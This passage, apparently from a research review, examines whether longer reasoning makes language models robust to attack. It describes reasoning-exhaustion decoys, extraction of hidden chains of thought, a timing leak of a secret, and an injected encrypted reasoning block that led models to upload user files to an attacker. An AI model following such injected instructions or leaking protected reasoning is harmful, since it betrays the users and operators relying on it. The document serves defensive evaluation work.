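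In a related attack, the attacker is the user, who wants to keep the server busy whether or not the answer is correct. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding questions that cause very long reasoning. Measuring each victim model's reasoning during training would have become slower as the attack improved, so they trained a small network to predict the length from the victim's internal activations, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds per question. The finished questions produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, and models wrote six to seven times as many tokens as they did for normal questions.

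Later attacks cover more kinds of systems. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to attack black-box reasoning models. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) places text where a robot's camera will see it, and reports that the text has to make the task seem to require more reasoning, because arbitrary text doesn't reliably slow the robot down. A robot's delay can be dangerous even if its eventual decision is right.

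### Budgets, alarms and filters

A maximum budget limits how much computation one request can use, but attackers can still use all of it. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, each response could have at most about 32,000 tokens and 10% of requests were malicious. Those requests took 64.3% of the computing time, about 16 times as much per request as ordinary ones, and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the server could handle. A lower cap would reduce this damage but also cut off responses to legitimate hard problems.

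A cap also limits whatever protection reasoning provides. In tests by Wu and colleagues, QwQ-32B followed more injected instructions when its reasoning budget was small. Suppose an operator caps reasoning at 8,000 tokens, and a model needs 2,000 to work out that an instruction on a web page did not come from the user. If the page also contains a decoy that takes 7,000 tokens, only 1,000 remain, which is too few to recognize the injection. Testers should therefore attack a capped model with a decoy and a prompt injection together.

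A minimum reasoning budget would counter "think less" attacks, but it would make the model use more tokens on every easy request. It also can't ensure that the model uses the extra tokens to reason about the safety rule, since a distraction can use them up.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible limit for agents that use tools. Software outside the agent gives each subtask a single token budget, estimated from normal runs, and reserves tokens before every model call. Retrying a subtask doesn't renew its budget. Interrupted subtasks can draw on a shared reserve, which also never refills. On ordinary tasks, agents succeeded about as often with these limits as without them. With a Qwen model, the success rate was 76% in both cases. With a DeepSeek model, it was 86% with the limits and 83% without.

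The design guarantees that total use stays below a fixed cap as long as the attacker can't tamper with the accounting. However, an attacker who can't push use past the cap may still be able to keep the agent from finishing its task.

Alarms on unusual length can catch crude attacks. Zaremba and colleagues point out that operators can see when a model reasons unusually little, and Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose images rarely exit early. The threshold has to suit the task, because o1 normally used eight times as many tokens on murder mysteries as on SQuAD questions. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it, but an alarm set at three times the normal length still limits an undetected attack to about three times the normal amount of reasoning. The operator also has to decide what happens after an alarm, since stopping the request denies service and running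 it again uses more compute.

Alarms that examine the text are a weaker safeguard. A detector that checked both input and output missed *ReasoningBomb*'s questions 98.4% of the time. Three commercial or open filters for malicious prompts also failed to flag Kumar and colleagues' decoys, which contain nothing harmful.

Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o remove irrelevant text before the reasoning model saw it. This cut reasoning to 450 tokens, below the normal 540, when the decoys were written to fit the surrounding document. But accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures), because the filter removed needed information along with the decoy. When the decoys were general-purpose, the model still used about 3,000 reasoning tokens after filtering and answered nothing correctly. Rewording the retrieved text worked better. The model then used 250 tokens with 50% accuracy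 on general-purpose decoys, and 820 tokens with 40% accuracy on fitted ones. These accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the undefended model scored 60% without an attack and 100% with one.

Kumar and colleagues also propose setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, which the attacker can't edit. That would stop a web page from increasing the computation. It would also stop the budget from rising when a simple question leads the model to a hostile page, which is when extra reasoning might help.

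## Removing the secrecy of the reasoning from the test

In most experiments linking longer reasoning to robustness, the attacker could see only the model's final answer. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from hiding the chain of thought, and that part would disappear if attackers could read it. Cryptographers have long held that a system should remain secure even when attackers know everything about it except the key, and vision researchers adopted this rule for image defenses.

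### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An enemy will eventually learn how a widely used system works, and replacing its design is much harder than replacing a lost key, which is short and quick to make.

Carlini and colleagues applied this principle to image defenses in 2019. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random noise drawn anew for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed list of random numbers added to the system's output scores fails the second. An attacker who expects scores of 2.0 and 5.0 and sees 2.7 and 4.6 can subtract to find that the secret numbers are 0.7 and −0.4.

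Some defenses rely on a secret key. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018), the attacker knows the algorithm and the training data and can see the classifier's output for any input, but doesn't have the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before classification. Its threat model is narrower, because it assumes the attacker never sees outputs produced with the correct key. Changing the key means retraining the model, which takes far more work than changing a password.

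### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, an image defense from 2023, depended on a secret that attackers could recover by querying it. It has three hidden parts: a mask $M$ that marks which pixels to keep, a pattern $Z$ that fills in the rest, and a permutation $P$ that shuffles the class labels. The system computes

$$g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big),\qquad t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z.$$

The developer trains the network $f$ to label ordinary images correctly and to give the shuffled label when the pattern is present. If the permutation turns 3 into 7, the network labels a plain "3" as 3 and a "3" with the pattern as 7. The system then translates the 7 back to 3. An attack on $f$ alone should fail against $g$. The designers argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to learn the secret.

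Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three parts without touching the server. Under the designers' own threat model, the attacker has $f$ and its gradients and can see the score that $g$ gives every class. On MNIST's 28-by-28-pixel images, the attack had three steps:

1. **The mask.** Carlini queried the system with a black image and then with 784 images that each had one pixel lit. If lighting a pixel left every score unchanged, the mask was covering that pixel.
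2. **The permutation.** Training had taught $f$ to switch from 3 to 7 when part of the image changed, so a perturbation that turns 3s into 7s is easier to find than one that turns them into 4s. Ten quick attack steps for each pair of classes showed which switch was easiest. This took no queries to the defended system.
3. **The pattern.** Carlini used gradient descent to find a pattern that made a copy of the system give the same scores as the real one. About 78 queries provide enough information, and the queries from the first step could serve again.

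Carlini trained 100 networks with different secrets and recovered the mask, permutation and pattern perfectly every time. An ordinary attack then produced the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time on the designers' released model, with a perturbation budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This reduced the claimed robustness from 98% to 8%. Accuracy fell to 0% when any wrong label counted as a success for the attack.

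In the original evaluation, attacks reportedly succeeded no more than 30% of the time with a budget of 2.0, twice the full range of pixel values. That result is impossible because such a budget lets an attacker replace the image with any other. The designers had not tried to extract the secret through queries. They also had not defined the set of possible patterns, so there was no standard way to generate a new secret.

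### Which kind of secret a chain of thought is

A hidden chain of thought is only partly random. The model samples a new chain on every run, so an attacker can't know in advance exactly what it will write. But the attacker's text influences the chain, and the model's parameters determine which chains are likely. Anyone who sees enough chains can learn how the model usually responds to an attack, and the developer can't change this behavior without changing the model.

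| Secret | How the defender replaces it | What queries can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise in an image purifier | The system draws new noise for every input | Nothing about the next draw |
| AI-Guardian's mask, pattern and permutation | By retraining the network | All of it |
| The chain on one particular run | The model samples a new chain | Nothing until the run has started |
| How a model usually reasons about an attack | By retraining or reconfiguring the model | Some or all of it, depending on what the provider shows |

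A test that follows Kerckhoffs's principle would let the attacker see the reasoning chains from earlier attempts but not the chain from the run being scored. Similarly, a fair test of a diffusion purifier reveals the noise sampled in earlier runs but not in the scored one.

### When the chain itself counts as output

In their tests of 12 open reasoning models, Wu and colleagues also considered an attacker who can read the reasoning. They used the same attacks and thinking budgets as before, but counted an attack as successful whenever the reasoning contained the material the attacker wanted, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful.

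R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% with a budget of 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Its robustness to attempts to extract a secret phrase from its instructions fell by roughly 60%. The models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

Part of this follows from the definition of failure. If a chain already contains a forbidden token, making it longer can't remove that token, so the chance of failure can only stay the same or rise as the chain grows. Wu and colleagues add a lower bound. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of being forbidden, the chance that at least one of $L$ tokens is forbidden is at least

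$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p=0.0001$, this is 1% for 100 tokens, about 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000.

The bound assumes that the risk per token never falls below $p$, whatever the model has already written. A model that has recognized an instruction as hostile may have almost no chance of following it later in the same chain. The results for R1-Qwen-14B also don't fit a constant risk. A failure rate of 10% at 100 tokens would require $p$ to be about 0.001, and robustness at 16,000 tokens would be practically zero instead of just below 20%. Either the risk per token falls as the chain grows, or some prompts are much riskier than others.

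Wu and colleagues point out that the importance of a forbidden token in the chain depends on the attacker's goal. A secret key is compromised once an attacker can read it, and dangerous instructions are as useful in the reasoning as in the answer. In a prompt injection, however, the attacker usually wants to change what the model finally says or does. A model whose reasoning discusses the injected instruction but which then ignores it has resisted the attack, even though this measure counts that as a failure. So although the fall from 90% to below 20% is the largest of these results, it is the least worrying in practice.

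These experiments measure harmful material in the chain. They don't show whether reading the chain helps an attacker design a better attack, because Wu and colleagues used existing attacks without adapting them to the reasoning.

### Tool calls during reasoning

Hiding the reasoning gives no protection if the model can act before it finishes reasoning. Some models search the web or call other software while reasoning, and an injected instruction can trigger these actions before there is a final answer to check.

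Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools from within their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning's robustness to injected instructions fell from 100% with a budget of 100 tokens to about 87% with 8,000. The evidence is preliminary because the models couldn't actually use tools. The 100-token budget is again a weak baseline, this time because the model may run out of tokens before it makes any call, harmless or harmful. A better test would also report how often the model makes the calls that its real task requires.

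### How providers hide reasoning and how it leaks

Developers of open models can't hide the reasoning from people who run the models themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide it in their hosted models and show users a summary or nothing. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) notes that all three companies have reported attempts to copy their models' abilities, including some that involved trying to make the models reveal their reasoning. Preventing such copying is a major reason for the secrecy, and stopping jailbreaks is not the main one.

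In 2026 these providers also sent the full reasoning to customers' software in encrypted form. The software returned it with the next request, so the model could continue its earlier reasoning without the provider storing the conversation. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined this system in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Green could not read or alter the encrypted blocks, but OpenAI and Anthropic accepted them in other conversations and from other accounts. This suggested that each company used a single key for all customers.

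Encryption can't fully hide the reasoning, because the model has to read the decrypted text to continue from it. A user who gets the model to repeat that text doesn't need the key. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden". The researchers recovered reasoning from models by all three companies, partly because a provider's less protected models could read encrypted reasoning from its stronger ones.

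In a public contest that Wu and colleagues describe, participants working by hand had already got OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts, or at least once per 800 attempts. Automated methods have since done much better.

Such methods are hard to judge because outsiders don't have the real chain to compare with. Panfilov and colleagues compared the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported, and the two were close on most problems. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same approach on GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that more than 99% of the lengths matched. A matching length doesn't prove that the words match. In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) could check the words on three open models, where their method recovered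 up to 66.4% of chains almost word for word. For five proprietary models, they had only lengths and summaries to compare.

Reasoning can also leak information that never appears as text. In one of Green's experiments, an application's instructions contained a secret that the model refused to reveal. Green got the model to reason much more when one bit of the secret was 1 than when it was 0, while the visible answer stayed the same. Green could then infer the bit from either the number of reasoning tokens or the response time. Better encryption would not stop this, because the leak comes from the amount of computation.

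An attacker may not need the original reasoning chain. Zhang (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained models to write detailed reasoning from a target model's answers and summaries. Where the real chains were available, the synthetic ones overlapped heavily with them. Training another model on the synthetic chains improved its reasoning. This shows that the synthetic chains are useful for copying abilities, but not that they would help someone plan a jailbreak.

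### What an attacker gains from the chain

One gain is direct access to material that the model left out of its answer. When Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 about car theft, its answer was harmless, but the reasoning they recovered contained information about theft methods that the answer had omitted. This is a single example, but it shows that the risk Wu and colleagues had measured in open models also exists in a commercial one.

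Attackers can also insert reasoning into a model's context. Panfilov and colleagues had one OpenAI model reason about a malicious instruction, then gave the encrypted result to GPT-5.6 Sol as if it were that model's own earlier reasoning. When they asked for a script to edit a presentation, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one that also uploaded the file to an attacker's server. In a longer test, Claude Opus 4.7 continued a research session that contained a similar encrypted block and uploaded its notes after every change. Panfilov and colleagues report no success rates for these demonstrations, and the attacker used the reasoning to deliver an instruction rather than to learn why earlier attacks had failed.

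Reading the chain would plausibly help an attacker improve an attack. Search attacks depend on knowing which failed attempts came close, and the chain may show whether the model overlooked an instruction, considered following it or recognized it as hostile. Other kinds of feedback have helped attackers. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiments, a jailbreak method that used the target's loss did much better than one that didn't, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

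The closest test on a reasoning model is Zaremba and colleagues' soft-token attack, which used recorded chains of thought to compute its gradient. They did not run the same attack without the chains, so the result doesn't show how much the chains helped. The missing experiment would give two copies of an attacker the same number of attempts and show the reasoning to only one of them.

### The case for keeping the reasoning hidden

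Secrecy can make attacks require many more attempts. At the contest's minimum rate of one success per 800 attempts, an attacker who wanted to read 50 reasoning chains might need 40,000 attempts just to collect them. This protection lasts only until someone finds a reusable method. For Anthropic's models, Panfilov and colleagues needed only one fixed prompt for all 120 programming problems in their main test.

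A provider can also change a hosted model after an attack becomes known, which nobody can do for downloaded copies of an open model. Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings to the providers before publishing, and by August 2026 the providers' changes had stopped the original attacks. In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) later tried three published extraction methods on Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a standard interface and recovered nothing. They used only one or two questions per method and did not adapt the methods to the new system, so their result shows that the known attacks had stopped working there but does not rule out a new one.

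Hiding the chain of thought from users also lets the provider keep a more informative version for monitoring. Developers often avoid training a model to keep harmful material out of its reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its intentions from the people monitoring it. The reasoning may then contain things that users should not see.

Keeping the reasoning secret prevents users from checking it. They can't see a malicious instruction inside an encrypted block, and a summary may be misleading. On one competition problem, Claude Opus 4.8's summary described a step-by-step solution, but the recovered reasoning began by recalling the answer.

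A tester can measure how much a system depends on secrecy by comparing the success rates of two attacks, one optimized with the earlier reasoning chains visible and the other with them hidden. Croce and colleagues similarly fixed a purifier's random seed to see how much of its robustness came from randomness. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time with the reasoning hidden and 60% with it visible. The operator can count on the 10% rate only while the reasoning stays secret, and should plan for 60% if an extraction method appears.

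## Where the comparison between image defenses and reasoning holds and where it fails

The case for expecting reasoning to disappoint as image defenses did is an argument by analogy with four premises:

1. An image purifier and a chain of thought are both intermediate computations on an input that the attacker has altered.
2. Most of the robustness that image defenses seemed to add came from attacks that did not properly account for this computation.
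3. Most tests of reasoning models use attacks with the same fault.
4. Reasoning has no source of protection that image defenses lacked.

The first three premises support only the modest conclusion that published results overstate how much reasoning protects a model. Concluding that reasoning adds almost no protection also requires the fourth premise, which is the hardest to defend.

| Property | Test-time image defenses | Reasoning models |
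|---|---|---|
| Input space | Pixel values within a fixed budget | Text, usually with no budget, and sometimes images |
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | Forbidden content, or an action the user didn't request |
| Ground truth | The image's original label | Clear for arithmetic and many prompt injections, disputed for harmful content |
| Gradient access | Available to a white-box attacker, sometimes only as an approximation | No ordinary gradient through a sampled chain, and none for users of hosted models |
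| Effect on ordinary accuracy | Usually none or a loss | Usually a gain |
| Cost to the defender | 2 to 518 times the base model's running time in nine defenses | More tokens for every request |
| Cost to the attacker | A similar multiple for each attack step | Often more attempts, though in a prompt injection the victim pays for the reasoning |

### How alike the two computations are

An experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, supports the first premise. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded the model's reasoning chains on mathematics questions before and after an attack, then swapped them. The model normally answered 70.67% of the clean questions correctly, but only 35.33% when given the chains from the attacked versions. When given the attacked questions with the clean chains, it answered 70.33% correctly.

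Nearly all the damage therefore passed through the chain, much as an attack on a purifier must pass through the purified image. A clean chain may already contain the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have recovered by reasoning for longer.

Extra computation can also have no effect on the answer. Some newer models use latent reasoning, which means they reason in a few continuous vectors instead of words. Chen and colleagues ran one such vision-language model, LVR, on clean images from a visual search test. It scored 72% whether they left its reasoning vectors alone, replaced them with those from attacked images, or set them all to zero. A tester should run this check before crediting the reasoning with any robustness.

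### The case that the precedent applies

The second premise holds for most of the image defenses that other researchers attacked, although DiffPure kept a substantial part of its robustness. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many of these defenses, gave another example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to AI alignment researchers. A defense published that year at a leading security conference had 92% accuracy on clean images and about 100% under its designers' own attack. Carlini changed one character in the code, reversing the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 5%.

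Carlini presented this history as a warning. Researchers had written about 9,000 papers on adversarial examples and made little progress, even though gradient descent gave them an automatic way to test a defense. Language models have no such test, and nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Carlini expected to judge a new image defense in two days, but knew of no one who could do the same for a language model.

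Carlini agreed, when asked, that text might be easier to defend than images, because a prompt contains far fewer separate values than a large image. This advantage depends on the sizes compared. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, more than the roughly $10^{3780}$ perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image within 8/255. Carlini was more concerned that researchers might solve the problem for text without being able to tell that they had.

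Rando and colleagues draw a similar lesson in a paper whose 2026 conference version is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They cite OpenAI's experiments with longer reasoning for the opposing view that newer models are harder to attack, and accept that this may be true on average. But they see barely any improvement in the worst case, since an attacker can still get harmful output from most models.

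The third premise is true of many published tests but not all. Nasr and colleagues call the adaptive testing of language model defenses "strictly *worse*" than that of image defenses a decade earlier, because researchers often reuse fixed sets of prompts. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 gave only one figure for prompt injection, a robustness score of 0.963 against attacks the company already knew about. But OpenAI's study of o1 included attackers that adapted to the model, and several groups have since trained attackers against particular reasoning models.

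Some researchers now limit their claims accordingly. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, claims robustness only to attacks chosen without reference to the defended model. The researchers also ran PISmith, a program that optimizes injections against a particular model. They didn't report its failure as evidence of robustness because the program received no signal for improving its attacks.

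Added computation makes thorough testing harder in both fields. A common gradient-guided attack on language models takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a suffix of 20 tokens. If each query required a complete reasoning chain of 5,000 tokens, one attack would make the model write 1.28 billion tokens. A tester without enough compute for this has to use a shorter attack or one that ignores the chain.

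Measured protection also shrank in both fields as attacks improved, but the evidence is not equivalent. Croce and colleagues compared each image defense with its base model, so they could measure what the added computation contributed. When a stronger attack defeats a reasoning model, this shows that the model is vulnerable but not whether reasoning helped, because the model might have been even more vulnerable without it.

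### The case that reasoning is different

A reasoning model can use the meaning of a rule, which an image purifier can't. Zaremba and colleagues point out that earlier defenses had to suit the perturbations an attacker might use, such as small changes to pixels, while a reasoning model can work from an instruction. In one of their examples, a prompt contained 22 worked problems that all gave the answer 42. The model considered following the pattern, noted that the examples were inside the block it was told to ignore, and correctly calculated 66 × 53 as 3,498.

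An attacker can respond by changing what the rule appears to mean. Nasr and colleagues got past one prompt injection detector with text that redefined the terms of the assigned task, so that a model asked to judge the sentiment of a message classified it as spam or normal instead. DiffPure's designers had also claimed that their purifier worked regardless of the type of perturbation, but it then failed against an attack with smoother changes. The fourth premise is too strong as stated because reasoning has a source of protection that purifiers lack, but this protection works only if the model interprets the rule correctly.

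Reasoning improves ordinary performance, which is useful whatever happens under attack. An operator who turns it on for better answers gets any extra robustness without further computation, while robustness is the only reason to spend computation on an image defense. But better performance doesn't imply robustness. Carlini and colleagues treat the two as separate kinds of progress, because image classifiers that outperform people can still do no better than random guessing under attack.

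Training a language model to perform better can make it easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attacks on versions of Tulu3-8B from successive stages of training. The version trained to follow instructions using only example answers was more robust to all three attacks than the later versions, which were trained further on people's preferences and then on tasks with checkable answers. Developers often use this last kind of training to teach reasoning. The result concerns changes to the model itself, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from letting a finished model reason for longer.

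Another objection is that real attackers seldom have gradients. The attacks that broke image defenses assumed full access to the system, but customers of a hosted model see only its output. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers have rarely had anything like a gradient and still find flaws through ingenuity, helped by software. They think testing a language model is more like this work than like attacking an image classifier. Attackers can also practice on open models, as Sabbaghi and colleagues did before they attacked o1-preview.

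The lack of gradients also makes failed attacks harder to interpret. Testers of image defenses could remove the perturbation budget and check that the attack then always succeeded. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* notes that this check doesn't carry over directly, because automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit. A failed attack may therefore mean either that the model is robust or only that the search was poor.

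It is hard to tell whether written reasoning is more robust than latent reasoning or only harder to attack. Chen and colleagues optimized five tokens to put in front of each mathematics question. This lowered the accuracy of CODI, a latent reasoning model, from 56.00% to 3.89%. Llama-3.2-1B, the model CODI was built from, wrote out its reasoning, and its accuracy fell only from 40.67% to 25.33%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a written chain gives a model more chances to correct an early mistake. But gradients pass more easily through continuous vectors than through sampled words, so the attack on Llama may have been weaker.

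A test without gradients only partly resolves this. Chen and colleagues put irrelevant statements containing numbers in front of the questions, and the latent models again lost more accuracy. Gradient access can't explain that result. However, the latent models are unusually sensitive to numbers, which appeared far more often in the optimized attacks on CODI than in those on Llama. This attack therefore favors models that write out their reasoning, and distractions without numbers might produce a smaller gap.

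### Logging and blocking repeated attempts

The operator of a hosted system can also record attacks, block accounts and add safeguards, while an attacker with a copy of an image classifier can experiment unobserved. In Anthropic's browser tests, safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, whether thinking was on or off. The operator of an image classifier could use similar measures.

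Blocking is also less useful against an attacker who tests injections privately and then places the best one on a web page. Each victim's agent may read the page only once, so no single account shows a series of failed attempts. Even when attacks are repeated, the operator has to detect them before one succeeds.

On his blog, software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 public attempts at prompt injection. He accepts that the training AI developers do appears to make such attacks much harder, but still advises against using these systems where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent and equally skilled, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, 1,000 more attempts would still have a 39% chance of at least one success. This limit would not apply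 to a more skilled attacker.

Part of the disagreement is about what a defense is for. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) distinguishes general robustness, robustness to the worst possible attack, and robustness to practical attacks. Logging and limited access can help against practical attacks without improving worst-case robustness. The precedent from image defenses is strongest for claims about worst-case robustness, because most evaluations of those defenses measured it.

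### The conflict over robust base models

Croce and colleagues found that none of five test-time image defenses improved an adversarially trained base model, but McDonald and colleagues found that reasoning helped most when the base model was adversarially trained. If reasoning works like purification, it's unclear why adversarial training would remove the benefit of the image defenses but increase the benefit of reasoning.

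The two groups may have measured different kinds of benefit. In the chain-of-thought tests on Attack-Bard, reasoning helped the two adversarially trained models about as much on clean images as on attacked ones. It made the models better at recognizing images, and adversarial training preserved that improvement under attack. An image purifier usually brings no general improvement for adversarial training to preserve. The data support this explanation, which removes much of the conflict because adversarial training provides the resistance to perturbations in both studies.

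It doesn't explain the white-box experiment, in which McDonald and colleagues lengthened the prompt instead of adding a chain of thought. Five copies of the defensive text made the attack on Delta2-LLaVA, the most robust model, take about 2.5 times as many steps. The text contained a correct description of the object, which the attacker couldn't alter. A purifier has no such trusted information about the image it is cleaning.

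The first copy of the description accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. Repeating it adds another 12.4 steps, but the averages have standard errors of eight to ten steps. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that adding trusted information helps than that adding computation does. To separate the two, a tester could replace the description with irrelevant text of the same length. A chain of thought is a harder case, because the model has to write its own description from the attacked image.

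Weak attacks could also explain part of the conflict. McDonald and colleagues tested chains of thought only under transferred attacks, which had also made some image defenses look more effective than they were. The existing data can't rule out the same problem for reasoning. Testing for it would require attacking a robust vision-language model while it reasons, at several reasoning lengths, and comparing any accuracy gain under attack with the gain on clean images.

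Results from text models confirm that protection can come from the base model instead of its chain of thought. Shah and colleagues trained models to process an attacked prompt much like a clean one. When they replaced a trained model's reasoning with a chain in which the undefended model had agreed to the harmful request, the trained model still refused. This shows that training can protect a model even from bad reasoning, but not whether longer reasoning would protect it further.

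Despite their results, Croce and colleagues called test-time defenses a promising area of research, provided that testers evaluate them thoroughly.

### When the rule does not settle the answer

In an image test, the correct label stays the same after a small perturbation. A rule against helping with illegal acts doesn't determine the right response to every request, so the tester may have no correct answer to check against. More computation can help a model apply the rule, but it can't settle questions its writers left open.

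Zaremba and colleagues encountered this problem when they reworded harmful requests in the past tense. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% on the reworded ones, and longer reasoning didn't seem to help. After reading samples, they again attributed the result to ambiguity. The 25% therefore includes both real failures and disagreements about the rule.

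Suppose reviewers disagree about 20 of 100 responses. Longer reasoning might lead the model to treat those 20 cases more consistently, but its measured robustness would still depend on which reviewer graded them. Automated graders don't remove the problem. Rando and colleagues warn that a defense can score almost perfectly if it filters output with a model similar to the grader, because both will miss the same attacks.

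Some researchers think that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model should never produce certain content in any context, whereas a classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless questions. Each answer may follow the rule even if the answers together reveal what the rule was meant to protect. If the attacker asks the questions in separate conversations, a model that reasons longer about one of them still has no access to the others.

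The right action can be uncertain even in a prompt injection, where a program can often check whether the attack succeeded. If a user asks an agent to handle the requests in an inbox, the agent has to follow some instructions written by other people. Nasr and colleagues found successful attacks that presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. The right action may depend on who wrote the message and what authority that person has, which the agent can't always determine from the text.

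*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* recommends testing each kind of harm separately. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure even for models whose developers never prohibited it, so a low score may reflect a different policy instead of a successful attack. Rando and colleagues favor narrow, exactly defined problems for scientific work. OpenAI's arithmetic tasks fit that description, but success on them doesn't show that a model will decide correctly when a rule has several reasonable interpretations.
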